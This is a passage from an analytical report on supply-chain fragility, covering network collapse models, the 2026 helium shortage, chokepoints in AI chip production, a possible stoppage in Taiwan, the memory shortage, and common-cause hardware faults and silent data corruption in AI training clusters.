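In all these cases the damage faded with distance and the rest of the economy kept working. Elliott and colleagues asked whether damage could instead grow until nothing worked. In their model, each product needs m essential inputs, and each firm has n possible suppliers for each input. Each link between a firm and a possible supplier works with probability x, independently of the others. A firm can produce if, for every input it needs, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce. The unknown is r, the share of firms that can produce, which they call the reliability of the network.

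A particular supplier can deliver only if it is working and the link to it is working, which has probability xr. The chance that all n suppliers of one input fail is (1 − xr)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one delivers is 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ. The firm needs this to happen for all m inputs. In a very long supply chain, its suppliers are in the same position as the firm itself, so they must have the same probability of working. This gives

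r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

When each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, the share of firms working, r, is about 97% when the strength of each link, x, is 90%, and about 86% when x is 85%. At x = 27/32, or 84.4%, r is 79%, and below that the only solution is zero. Lowering x from 85% to 84% therefore takes the economy from 86% of firms working to none. Elliott and colleagues plot the same case and describe a jump from zero to more than 70%, which agrees with this calculation.

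The collapse is sudden because failures reinforce one another. If links become a little weaker, a few more firms stop operating. Their customers then have fewer working suppliers, so more of them stop too, and the damage grows at each stage. Second suppliers can contain the damage only when the strength of the links is above the threshold.

This cliff appears only when products need several inputs and firms rely on particular suppliers. If each product needed only one specialised input, with two possible suppliers, r would be (2x − 1)/x². Production would still reach zero when x fell to 50%, but it would decline gradually, with 8% of firms working at x = 51%. There would also be no cliff if firms could always find working suppliers and only delivery could fail. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, 95% of firms would then be working at x = 84% and 88% at x = 75%.

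The link reliability below which production collapses depends on how many essential inputs a product needs and how many suppliers each input has. Adding a third supplier for each input lowers this threshold from 84% to about 65%. Adding a third essential input instead raises it to about 90%, and with ten essential inputs and two suppliers for each, it is about 97%. An economy that makes more complex products therefore needs more dependable links to avoid collapse.

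### What unlimited depth exaggerates

The equation for r assumes that supply chains have unlimited depth, meaning that every firm has specialised suppliers, which have specialised suppliers of their own, and so on for ever. Real chains end at some point, because firms far enough up the chain use standard materials that they can buy from anyone. To see how much this matters, one can start with those firms, all of them working, and apply the formula one tier at a time. The table shows the share of firms working at different depths with two inputs and two suppliers for each:

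| Strength of each link (x) | 5 tiers | 10 tiers | 20 tiers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 87% | 83% | 79% | 0% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Just below the threshold, assuming unlimited depth is badly misleading. At x = 84%, most firms twenty tiers down still work, and the share of working firms falls below half only after 47 tiers. With chains of five tiers, that share declines gradually as x falls, though at an increasing rate, and never drops suddenly. When x falls from 90% to 75% in a five-tier economy, half of the firms that were working stop. In the comparison where firms can always find working suppliers, the share that can produce falls only from 98% to 88%.

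Elliott and colleagues state the assumption openly, and they prove that the curve for finite chains approaches the one with the cliff as the chains get deeper. They give less guidance on how many tiers count as deep, and the table suggests that this depends on the shock. A shock that takes the economy just past the threshold causes collapse only when chains have dozens of tiers, while a severe one can do so with fewer than ten.

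Other simplifications affect the result. A firm in the model either produces or doesn't, and it holds no stock. A real firm with a month of parts can wait out a short failure, so the model fits long interruptions better than brief ones. The model also assumes that links fail independently, which makes the network look safer than it is, because two suppliers that share a plant can fail together. Elliott and colleagues argue that the cliff remains if failures are partial, if firms have imperfect substitutes, or if products differ in how many inputs and suppliers they have. In the last case, they find that the network is only as strong as its weakest product, because when a small shock hits a product at its threshold, every product that uses it, directly or indirectly, also fails.

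### Why firms might end up near the edge

A government that could choose the strength of every link would keep the economy well away from the threshold for collapse, because close to it a little extra spending on reliability produces an enormous gain. But firms decide separately how much to spend on visiting suppliers, checking odd instructions or keeping a second source ready. This spending also helps a firm's customers and their customers, who pay it little or nothing for the extra safety. When a firm's suppliers are already reliable, it can save money by relying on them and neglecting its own precautions.

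Competition adds to the problem because new firms enter a dependable and profitable industry, profits fall, and every firm has less reason to spend money on dependable links. Elliott and colleagues show that this process can stop exactly at the threshold, and that it does so in a range of economies with middling productivity relative to the cost of maintaining relationships. Economies with high productivity stay safely above the threshold. A modest subsidy for reliability would raise output without moving the network away from the threshold, and firms may stay there even if they know that a shock could come.

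Elliott and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how close any real economy is to its threshold. It is plausible that firms have an incentive to spend too little on reliability, because their customers benefit from precautions without paying for them. The claim that firms end up exactly at the threshold depends much more on the details of the model, including its very deep supply chains, because a chain with only five tiers has no precise threshold.

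### Could finance, power and trade fail together?

In the model, a network collapses when every link weakens slightly at once, but never because a single factory fails, even at the threshold. People who fear a general collapse therefore worry less about a particular fire or earthquake than about the few services that nearly every firm uses.

Credit is one of these shared services. When something goes wrong, some firms can fill an order only if a bank lends them money, so a small tightening of credit makes many supply links slightly less dependable. Uncertainty about new trade rules and backlogs in the commercial courts that enforce contracts have the same effect. Even more firms depend on electricity. These services also depend on one another and on industry. A firm that can't deliver may not repay its loans, which leaves its bank with less to lend to others. Power companies need spare parts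 from factories that need power. If all of these services failed together across the world, no region would be left intact to send help.

Elliott and colleagues describe how one industry's collapse could harm others even if they share no specialised suppliers. When one supply network collapses, ordinary goods that other networks buy on the open market become scarcer and more expensive. That lowers the other networks' productivity, and some that were safe become so fragile that another small shock can make them collapse. They conclude that in an economy made up of many networks, a small shock brings down only the fragile ones, so total output falls suddenly, but not to zero.

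The quick recoveries from local disasters in America and Japan are reassuring, but they cannot show that an economy would recover from a general disaster. Barrot and Sauvagnat confirmed that their result did not come from events that struck many suppliers at once. In 2011, the four worst-hit prefectures made up less than a tenth of Japan's economy, and the country's banks and most of its factories were intact. The model also predicts that an economy will absorb a local disaster of this kind.

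One detail from Japan does favour the pessimists, because industry recovered more slowly from the disaster that damaged a service everyone shared, the power supply. Carvalho and colleagues report that Molly Schnell and David Weinstein found industrial production took much longer to recover in 2011 than after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, and linked this to a large and lasting fall in the energy supply. Carvalho and colleagues think supply chains are also part of the explanation, so power may account for only some of the difference.

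Other shocks have weakened links throughout an economy. Elliott and colleagues cite evidence from Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer that this happened in the former Soviet Union when it moved to a market economy and old arrangements between enterprises broke down. That case shows that an economy can lose a great deal of output without losing its factories. The COVID-19 pandemic weakened links more globally, as delays and congestion made many suppliers less dependable at the same time. Firms often couldn't tell which deliveries would fail next. No general collapse followed, but banks and power grids kept working, so the pandemic did not test the combination of failures that pessimists fear most.

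On this evidence, a forecaster should expect a local failure to do roughly twice the damage it would without supply chains, and most of the surrounding economy to keep going. A shock that hit credit, power or contracts everywhere could do far more harm. A worldwide collapse with no recovery is possible in theory, but it would require several shared services to fail together and stay down despite efforts to repair them. None of the cases here comes close to that. The probability of such a collapse is probably small, and any precise figure would be a guess.

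### When a loss outlasts its cause

An economy can recover without making up the production it lost. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that customer firms never regained the sales they lost, but the disasters' effect on sales growth was temporary. In a collapse, production stays down after the fire is out or the port has reopened, which can happen only if something stops firms from starting again.

One possible reason is that firms need one another's products to restart. In Elliott and colleagues' original model, recovery can begin with firms that use only standard materials and then spread down the chain. Suppose instead that there are no such firms because suppliers depend on each other in a circle, and that each firm can produce this month only if its suppliers produced last month. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the equation at x = 90% has solutions at zero, about 54% and 97%. If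 more than 54% of firms are still working when the links return to their usual strength, production climbs back to 97%. If only half are working, production keeps falling, and after ten months fewer than 1% of firms are still working, even though the original cause has gone. Stocks, imports or help from an unaffected region would break the circle, so this danger grows as a shock becomes more widespread.

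A loss can also persist because firms close while they wait for their suppliers to recover. Cash, like a stock of parts, gives a firm a limited time to survive, for example if it must pay its workers for six months with no income. If its suppliers take longer than that to recover, they will have lost a customer. Carvalho and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of their study supports this concern. When they looked only at firms in the disaster area that closed for good, they found significant losses among customers as far as three links away.

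Firms that survive may still hesitate to rebuild. Investing in a supplier relationship is worthwhile only if the supplier can get its own inputs, which depends on whether other firms are rebuilding too. If each firm waits for the others, none of them will rebuild. In their main analysis, Elliott and colleagues assume that firms coordinate on the best available outcome after a shock. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and that firms might all stop investing, which would make the damage last much longer. A government or a very large customer could end the wait by promising to buy.

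Carvalho and colleagues found that the Japanese firms with business partners in the disaster area tended to form new links. They could do so because the rest of the country still had working firms. Research on American disasters suggests that such changes take several quarters. A supplier's failure will therefore usually appear in a forecast as a delay of months. It becomes a lasting change of course when no alternative supplier is left, or when finding one takes longer than the customers can survive.

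## Where the supply of AI chips could break

An AI chip passes through factories in several countries before it reaches a data centre, and at some stages one or two companies do nearly all the work. A stage with so few suppliers and no quick substitute is a chokepoint. In 2026 a war in the Gulf cut off Qatari helium, a chipmaking material whose supply seemed to be a chokepoint. Some analysts expected the shortage to affect chip plants within weeks, but by November there was no sign that any had shut.

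### From quartz to data centre

Manufacturers melt purified silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, draw out a single large crystal and slice it into thin discs called wafers. Most of the purest quartz comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers.

A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds circuits on the wafer in hundreds of steps. It prints the finest patterns by extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* calls them the only tools that can print features smaller than 7 nanometres. Chinese fabs have reached about that size with older machines by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and wastes more chips. If ASML stopped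 deliveries, fabs could keep using their existing machines while spare parts lasted, so the industry would stop growing long before it stopped producing chips.

Fabs also need a constant flow of gases. In the opinion piece *Ever heard of Fluorspar?*, Powell argues that people worry too little about the fluorine gases used for etching and cleaning, and about tungsten hexafluoride, which fabs use to deposit metal. Production is concentrated in China, whose own fabs need more each year. If he is right, exports could shrink even without a ban.

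Fabricating advanced processors is the most concentrated stage after EUV machines. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and is the only manufacturer of Nvidia's leading AI processors, according to the Daily Herald's *Iran war choke-points begin to cast doubt on global chip supply*.

Each AI processor works alongside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. Three companies make HBM: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC does most of this work too, mainly in Taiwan. In 2025, advanced chips from its plant in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so that plant could not yet supply finished chips independently of Taiwan.

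| Stage | Main suppliers | What customers could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Two companies at Spruce Pine | Stocks, and synthetic quartz at a higher price |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, about half | Other wafer makers, if they have spare capacity |
| Helium | United States and Qatar, about three-quarters | Stocks, recycling and gas taken from other users |
| EUV machines | ASML alone | Installed machines, or older ones with more exposures |
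| Advanced logic chips | TSMC, about 90% | Samsung or Intel, after redesigning the chip |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Very little before new factories open in 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Other packaging companies, after testing and expansion |

A finished AI chip needs all seven stages. If each had a 2% chance a year of a serious stoppage (an illustrative figure), and the stoppages were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 13% a year. They are not all independent, since an event in Taiwan could stop both fabrication and packaging. A supplier's market share is also a poor guide to how long a stoppage would last. Customers need to know how long they can manage without the supplier, and the helium shock tested this for an unusually long time.

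### The helium shock of 2026

Chipmakers blow helium across the back of a wafer to carry away heat during etching, and they use it to find tiny leaks in vacuum chambers. Helium comes out of the ground mixed with natural gas, and Qatar separates it at Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefied natural gas plant. In 2025, Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium, and the United States produced 81 million. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan suggested neon as a possible replacement but thought it might cost 10,000 times as much.

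The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 (TASS, *Qatar’s LNG exports hit highest level since start of US-Iran conflict*). Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, almost stopped. Qatar halted production at Ras Laffan on 2 March after drone attacks, and missiles hit the site later that month. The state gas company then said the damage would take years to repair and cut annual helium exports by 14% (Chan, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, 2026).

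That 14% of Qatar's exports is only about 5% of the world's supply. The recovery time for the rest of the missing helium was different because it depended mainly on restarting undamaged equipment and getting ships through the strait. Qatar's energy minister thought normal deliveries could resume within weeks to months of the war's end, according to IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*.

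Helium is hard to stockpile during such a wait. Exporters ship it as a very cold liquid in insulated containers that hold it for 35 to 48 days. After that, the helium warms into gas and escapes through the safety valves. About 200 of these containers, which cost about $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East when the war began, so suppliers elsewhere were short of containers as well as helium.

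Chipmakers in Asia depended heavily on Qatar for helium. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reported that Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Hsiao considered Taiwan the most exposed major buyer. Tom's Hardware instead named South Korea, which bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar. The two figures may not cover exactly the same gases.

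The United States and Iran signed a truce in June, and Qatar prepared to resume shipments, but American strikes began again on 8 July. Two days later China banned helium exports (Xinhua, *China imposes temporary export ban on helium*, 2026). The order had no end date and named no exemptions (Avcioglu, *China temporarily bans helium exports with immediate effect*, 2026). A government spokesman said China imports much of its helium and wanted to protect domestic supply (Xinhua, *China to adjust export controls on helium based on supply-demand changes*, 2026). China produced only 1.6% of the world's helium (Zafar, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, 2026), so the ban removed little gas from the market, but a similar ban by a large exporter would have been far more serious.

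In late November the war was in its ninth month. The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026) projected 3.3 million tonnes of Qatari LNG exports for November, about half the prewar level. Most of the tankers switched off their tracking signals to avoid attack. Helium production depends on LNG production, so some helium was probably available at Ras Laffan again. But helium travels in its own containers, and its supply may have recovered more slowly than LNG exports.

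### Predictions and outcomes

In March the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Chan that the real shortage was a few weeks away. Tom's Hardware wrote that chip plants were weeks from being affected, and Fitch, the credit-rating agency, warned that the situation would get worse quickly if the war went on. The Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* suggested that chipmaking could face meaningful constraints if the disruption lasted until the end of summer, which it did.

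TSMC, however, said it expected no significant impact, and Kornbluth himself pointed out that gas companies would supply chipmakers and hospitals first. In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (2026), Hutcheson, an analyst at the research company TechInsights, predicted little effect on chip sales. He looked at nine earlier industry disasters, including one that removed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. In the year after each disaster, chip sales averaged slightly above their five-year trend. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) also found no immediate threat.

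The calmer forecasts were right about chips. *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reported no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks of war. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the helium shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruption. In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

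The predicted helium shortage did happen, though. Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, had tripled by the seventh month, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. One of the three companies supplying helium to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker near Minneapolis, was rationing it. A University of Chicago laboratory's supplier offered half of the previous year's amount, so the researchers had to decide which magnets to sacrifice if they could not find more. They found a second supplier, which later warned that it was about to run out. Kornbluth had expected the first months to be the worst, but this laboratory's trouble lasted much longer.

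"No measurable effect" does not rule out a small loss of production. AI companies were buying every advanced chip they could get, and some memory prices rose tenfold in a year, so sales could have grown even if a few production lines slowed. Chipmakers also had reasons to reassure their investors. But a large loss at TSMC, SK Hynix or Samsung would have been hard to hide from customers waiting for chips.

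Hutcheson sensibly started with the record of nine disasters, which made him consider what usually happens instead of what might. The record is weaker evidence that a serious shortage can't happen. Even if the nine were typical and independent, the record would be compatible with a chance of collapse as high as 28% per disaster, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance (0.72⁹) of nine disasters without a collapse. Hutcheson credited the industry's supply-chain managers, whom he called the best in the world. They did prepare well, but they also had advantages they hadn't created.

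### What absorbed the shock

Chipmakers use between a fifth and a quarter of the world's helium, or about 38 to 48 million cubic metres a year. Without Qatar, the world produced about 127 million. If chipmakers had received all the helium they wanted, other users would have had to cut their consumption by a little over 40%, not far from the 50% ration at the Chicago laboratory.

Priority for chipmakers was therefore enough, in principle, to keep every fab supplied, even without stocks or new production. Much of that priority came from price. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the credit-rating company Moody's told Petroni and Orru (*Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*) that chip companies can outbid nearly all other users because they barely notice the cost. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of making a chip, and a stopped fab is extremely expensive.

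This explains why a shortage of a cheap input with no substitute did so little damage here. Hulten's rule fails badly when producers lose half of such an input, but fabs lost very little of theirs because makers of other products could manage with less, or had to. The economy still bore a loss, but it shifted from chips to laboratories and other users, so it would not appear in chip sales figures.

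But priority alone could not move the helium. Asian chipmakers had to find new suppliers, and those suppliers had to get containers to them. Stocks gave the chipmakers some time. The consultant Richard Brook thought they could store about six weeks' supply, while other estimates for TSMC and the Korean companies were several months. Larger reserves lay underground. In 2025 the gas company Linde opened a salt cavern in Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic metres), enough to replace about sixteen months of Qatari production. The cavern may have held less than that when the war began, but another gas company, Air Products, said that its own Beaumont cavern had helped it keep supplying customers.

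Recycling made helium stocks last longer. Hutcheson reported that TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses. A fab that recovers 85% needs to buy only 15 units for every 100 it uses, so a stock equal to six weeks of total use would last forty weeks. This may be one reason estimates of chipmakers' stocks differed so much, since "six weeks' supply" can mean six weeks of use or six weeks of purchases. Samsung also had a recycling system but was still working to install it more widely.

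By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as Qatari supply falters*). By October, American helium exports were 70% higher than before the war, CBS News reported from census data. Fabs thus replaced their dependence on Qatar with dependence on the United States. Wyoming produces about 20% of the world's helium, and most American helium comes from a single plant there.

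If the Wyoming plant had also failed, the world would have lost another 20% of its normal helium production. The remaining 89 million cubic metres would still have been about twice what chipmakers need, but other users would have had to cut their consumption by roughly two-thirds. An American export ban could have hurt foreign fabs more. Countries other than the United States and Qatar produce only about 46 million cubic metres in total, some of it in Russia, whose exports are under Western sanctions. That is about as much as all chipmakers use, and hospitals in those countries would have wanted it too.

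Luck therefore played a part, since no second large producer failed and the US government did not restrict exports. The government had also finished selling its own helium reserve in 2024, so it could have done less to help if private stocks had run low. Still, the known quantities make a general chip stoppage look unlikely even without unusual luck, as long as trade continued. A fab with six weeks of helium kept running, even though its supplier needs years to recover fully, because it found replacement gas before its stock ran out. Planners usually compare a fab's stock with its supplier's recovery time, which would have wrongly suggested that the fab was certain to stop.

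### Neon, quartz and Nexperia

Three earlier scares followed a similar pattern, though one did stop factories. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies that purified about half the world's chip-grade neon had to close. Lasers in older lithography machines need neon, so commentators feared fabs would run out. Prices rose many times over, but fabs kept working. Many had built up stocks and found other suppliers after prices rose in 2014, following Russia's seizure of Crimea. They also used less neon per wafer, and Chinese producers increased their output.

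In September 2024, floods from Hurricane Helene stopped production at both quartz companies in Spruce Pine. Reports put the town's share of the world's high-purity quartz at 70–90% and warned of a long interruption. The floods damaged roads, power lines and homes much more than the mines. One of the two companies, Sibelco, restarted after about two weeks, before its customers' stocks would have run out. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the mines closed for a year.

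Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple transistors and diodes that sell for pennies. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving it power over the company's management. China responded by blocking exports from the Chinese plant that finishes most of Nexperia's products. Honda halted production in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada, and other carmakers warned of shutdowns. In November, China began to allow exports again and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the dispute inside the company continued.

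A car needs many such parts, and carmakers kept few in stock. They were willing to pay far more than the normal price, but they could not switch to replacements quickly, because engineers must test a new part before putting it in a car. Helium from Texas, by contrast, can replace helium from Qatar because the two are the same. Barrot and Sauvagnat found a similar pattern in the United States, where disasters that hit suppliers hurt their customers mainly when the suppliers made specialised products.

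AI processors are among the most specialised products made, so disruptions to the supply of neon, quartz and helium are poor guides to what would happen if TSMC stopped production. The disruption to Nexperia's supply is a somewhat better guide, even though its products are among the simplest in electronics.

### A shortage caused by demand

In late 2026 the chip industry had a severe shortage of memory, caused by demand rather than by a war or a storm. AI data centres were buying memory chips faster than the three large makers could add capacity. Some prices had risen tenfold in a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. SK Hynix had sold its entire production of ordinary memory and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through 2029. Large new factories were not due until 2028, and SK Hynix's finance chief expected supply to remain tight through 2030.

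Producers were making more memory during this shortage, but demand grew even faster, so prices rose without the fall in production that raises them after a supply shock. As with helium, the richest buyers were supplied first. AI companies got most of what they needed, while makers of other electronics raised their prices or used less memory. Microsoft's Xbox cost a third more than a year earlier, and Motorola halved the storage in one of its phones.

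The AI boom caused the memory shortage, so a forecaster who extends recent growth in computing power already includes much of the shortage's effect, and would count it twice by adding a separate "memory crisis". The shortage can still slow that growth later. Counterpoint Research, a market-analysis firm, expected capacity for DRAM, the main kind of memory in short supply, to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI uses 30% of all memory now and that its needs double every year. It would need about half of the world's production after one year, four-fifths after two, and more than all of it after three, so its growth would have to slow even if no factory failed.

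The shortage also leaves no spare capacity to cover an accident. If an earthquake stopped a large memory plant, the other two companies would have no idle lines and few unsold chips to make up the loss. AI companies could not get much more by outbidding phone makers, who would already have cut back. Wack's planners noticed the same danger in an oil market with no spare production.

### If Taiwan stopped making chips

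The physical effects of a conflict over Taiwan would depend on whether it damaged the fabs or only cut them off. A blockade could stop the fabs within weeks without an attack on them. Taiwan imports 97% of its energy and keeps about 11 days of LNG in reserve, compared with at least 52 days in South Korea. Taiwan's government plans to raise the legal minimum to 14 days in 2027. During the Gulf war, Taiwan replaced missing Qatari gas by buying cargoes elsewhere, but that would not work if ships could not reach its ports.

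TechInsights' *Why the Strait of Hormuz is a Semiconductor Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2026) argued that electricity was a greater danger to Asian fabs than helium. Two days later, Hutcheson, at the same company, reported no measurable effect from the helium shortage. The two positions are compatible because a fab can buy helium from another continent but needs constant power from its local grid, and a power failure can ruin the wafers in its machines.

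Making an advanced chip takes about three months. If a two-month blockade shut the fabs for six weeks and ruined all the unfinished wafers, and engineers then needed a month to restart, the first new chips would appear about five and a half months after the shutdown. If the wafers survived, chip output would resume only a little over two months after the shutdown. A war that destroyed the fabs would cut supply for years.

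Published estimates of the cost differ widely. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped production for a year, electronics companies worldwide would lose about $490 billion in revenue. In 2022 the research company Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue of companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's output.

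The largest of these numbers is about twenty times the smallest, mostly because they measure different losses. The $490 billion figure covers one industry, while Rhodium included many more but left out sanctions and military action. Bloomberg's figure is for a war involving the United States, and it covers the damage to trade and financial markets as well as the missing chips. The first two estimates also use revenue, so they count the value of some chips more than once. The 2021 figure is out of date, since large technology companies planned to spend about $650 billion on AI in 2026 alone. An AI forecaster can't work out from any of the three how many processors would be lost.

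If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the world would lose most of its new advanced processors and almost all of Nvidia's, except those that TSMC's foreign plants could make and someone else could package. Samsung and Intel could make some replacements, but chip designers fit each design to one manufacturer's process. Redesigning an advanced processor, testing it and scaling up production would probably take more than a year, and all of TSMC's other customers would be asking for the same capacity.

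People also disagree about how long rebuilding would take. The 2021 report estimated that it would take at least three years and $350 billion of investment. TSMC's Arizona plant took about four and a half years from its announcement in May 2020 to volume production at the end of 2024, even with the help of experienced engineers and suppliers in Taiwan. Its first plant in Japan, which makes older kinds of chip, took less than three years from the start of construction. In an emergency, governments might waive permits and pay for work around the clock, but replacing the EUV machines could still take years. ASML delivered 44 of them in 2024. If the destroyed fabs had contained 150 (an illustrative number), replacing them would take more than three years of ASML's production at that rate, with none left for other customers.

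AI would not stop in the meantime, since the processors already in data centres would go on working. A forecaster has to separate this installed stock from the flow of new chips. Suppose that the stock is 100 today and that companies had planned to double it every year. The table compares this plan with two invented losses, in which nothing wears out:

| Years after the loss | Planned stock | Stock with no new chips | Stock with a tenth of the planned new chips |
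|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 130 |
| 3 | 800 | 100 | 170 |

After three years without new chips, companies would have the same computing power they started with, but only an eighth of what they had planned. If 5% of the chips failed each year, computing power would fall to about 86% of the starting level. Companies that had planned to train larger models would have to take processors away from serving customers, or not train them.

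The first months would be easier than the table implies, because companies could still install processors that were already packaged, in transit or waiting for data center space. The faster AI companies expect to grow, the further a long stoppage would put them behind their plans. A company that didn't want to expand could keep running its existing computers for years, as long as it could replace broken parts.

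## Hardware faults that hit many machines at once

Computers in large data centres break all the time. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the training of Google's Gemini 2.5 models several times an hour. Training runs survive such failures because the software saves its progress regularly and working machines take over from broken ones. This works well when machines fail one at a time for unrelated reasons, but much less well in a common-cause failure, when several components fail for one shared reason, because the spare may fail along with the machine it was meant to replace.

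### How much a spare helps

Suppose either of two machines can do a job alone, and each has a 1% chance of being down when needed. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000.

The beta-factor model adds a shared cause. Each machine fails with probability p. A share b of those failures comes from a cause that stops both machines, and the rest come from faults in that machine alone. The chance that both fail is then about

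(1 − b)²p² + bp

The first term is the probability of two separate failures at once, and the second is the probability of a failure from the shared cause. With illustrative values of p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the terms are 0.000081 and 0.001. Their sum is about 0.0011, eleven times the probability if the failures were independent, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. The same formula applies to the earlier example of two suppliers that depend on the same chemical plant, with p = 0.1 and b = 0.5.

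Adding more machines hardly changes the result:

| Number of machines | Chance that all fail, independent causes | Chance that all fail, one-tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The nuclear industry led the development of these methods, starting with the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The beta-factor model is the simplest of them. It assumes that a common cause stops every component in the group, according to PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model*. That assumption is reasonable for two pumps in the same room but often too pessimistic for thousands of computers, since a bad update or a fire may reach only some of them. The value of b also depends on the type of danger. Two identical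 computers in different countries have almost no chance of burning in the same fire, but the same software update may well crash both.

### Processors that return wrong answers

A processor with a subtle defect can return a wrong number without signaling an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes an early case in which engineers traced missing database rows to a defective processor.

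Many of these chips are already defective when they leave the factory. Testing each one for more than a few minutes is usually too expensive, and a fault may appear only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures and voltages. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data-centre records that about 5,000 chips in every million are defective but pass the manufacturer's tests. The industry expects at most 500. About 1,000 in every million corrupt data silently, and Meta (2025) gives a similar rate of about one fault per thousand devices. Across eleven of Google's computing platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer platforms were not clearly better.

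Other faults appear after months of use. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, about a third in the first six months, and 40% after around a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues also found many late failures, but attribute them to manufacturing flaws that get worse in use rather than to normal ageing. If ordinary wear is the cause, thousands of identical processors installed together and used equally heavily could start to fail in the same few months. A sample of 23 GPUs is too small to show which explanation is right.

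A large training run should therefore expect silent corruption fairly often. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, all from 13 GPUs. For a run on 10,000 GPUs, that is one incident every eight days. Older figures are similar. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected an incident every week or two when it trained its first Gemini models. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) recounts that Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have more than one incident a day. But that rate fell as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

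Most of these defects are unique to one chip. Lei and colleagues found faults in different parts of different GPUs, so repeating the calculation on a second GPU will usually produce a different result and expose the error. A design flaw would be harder to find this way, because every chip of that model could return the same wrong answer.

During training, however, a fault in one chip can affect every machine. The machines work on different data and combine their results after each step, so a wrong number from one GPU can enter every copy of the model.

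### Finding the faulty chip

Standard tests miss many defective chips. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance, and runs much shorter tests alongside ordinary work. At ByteDance, the manufacturer's diagnostic tests took hours and identified only two of eight machines that Lei and colleagues knew to be faulty. All eight had passed strict tests before entering service, so they were probably harder to catch than the average defective machine. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. When they repeated the calculations that had revealed the problem, some GPUs made an error every time and others only once in 100 million attempts. Codes that correct errors in stored data don't help much either, because most of these errors happen in the arithmetic.

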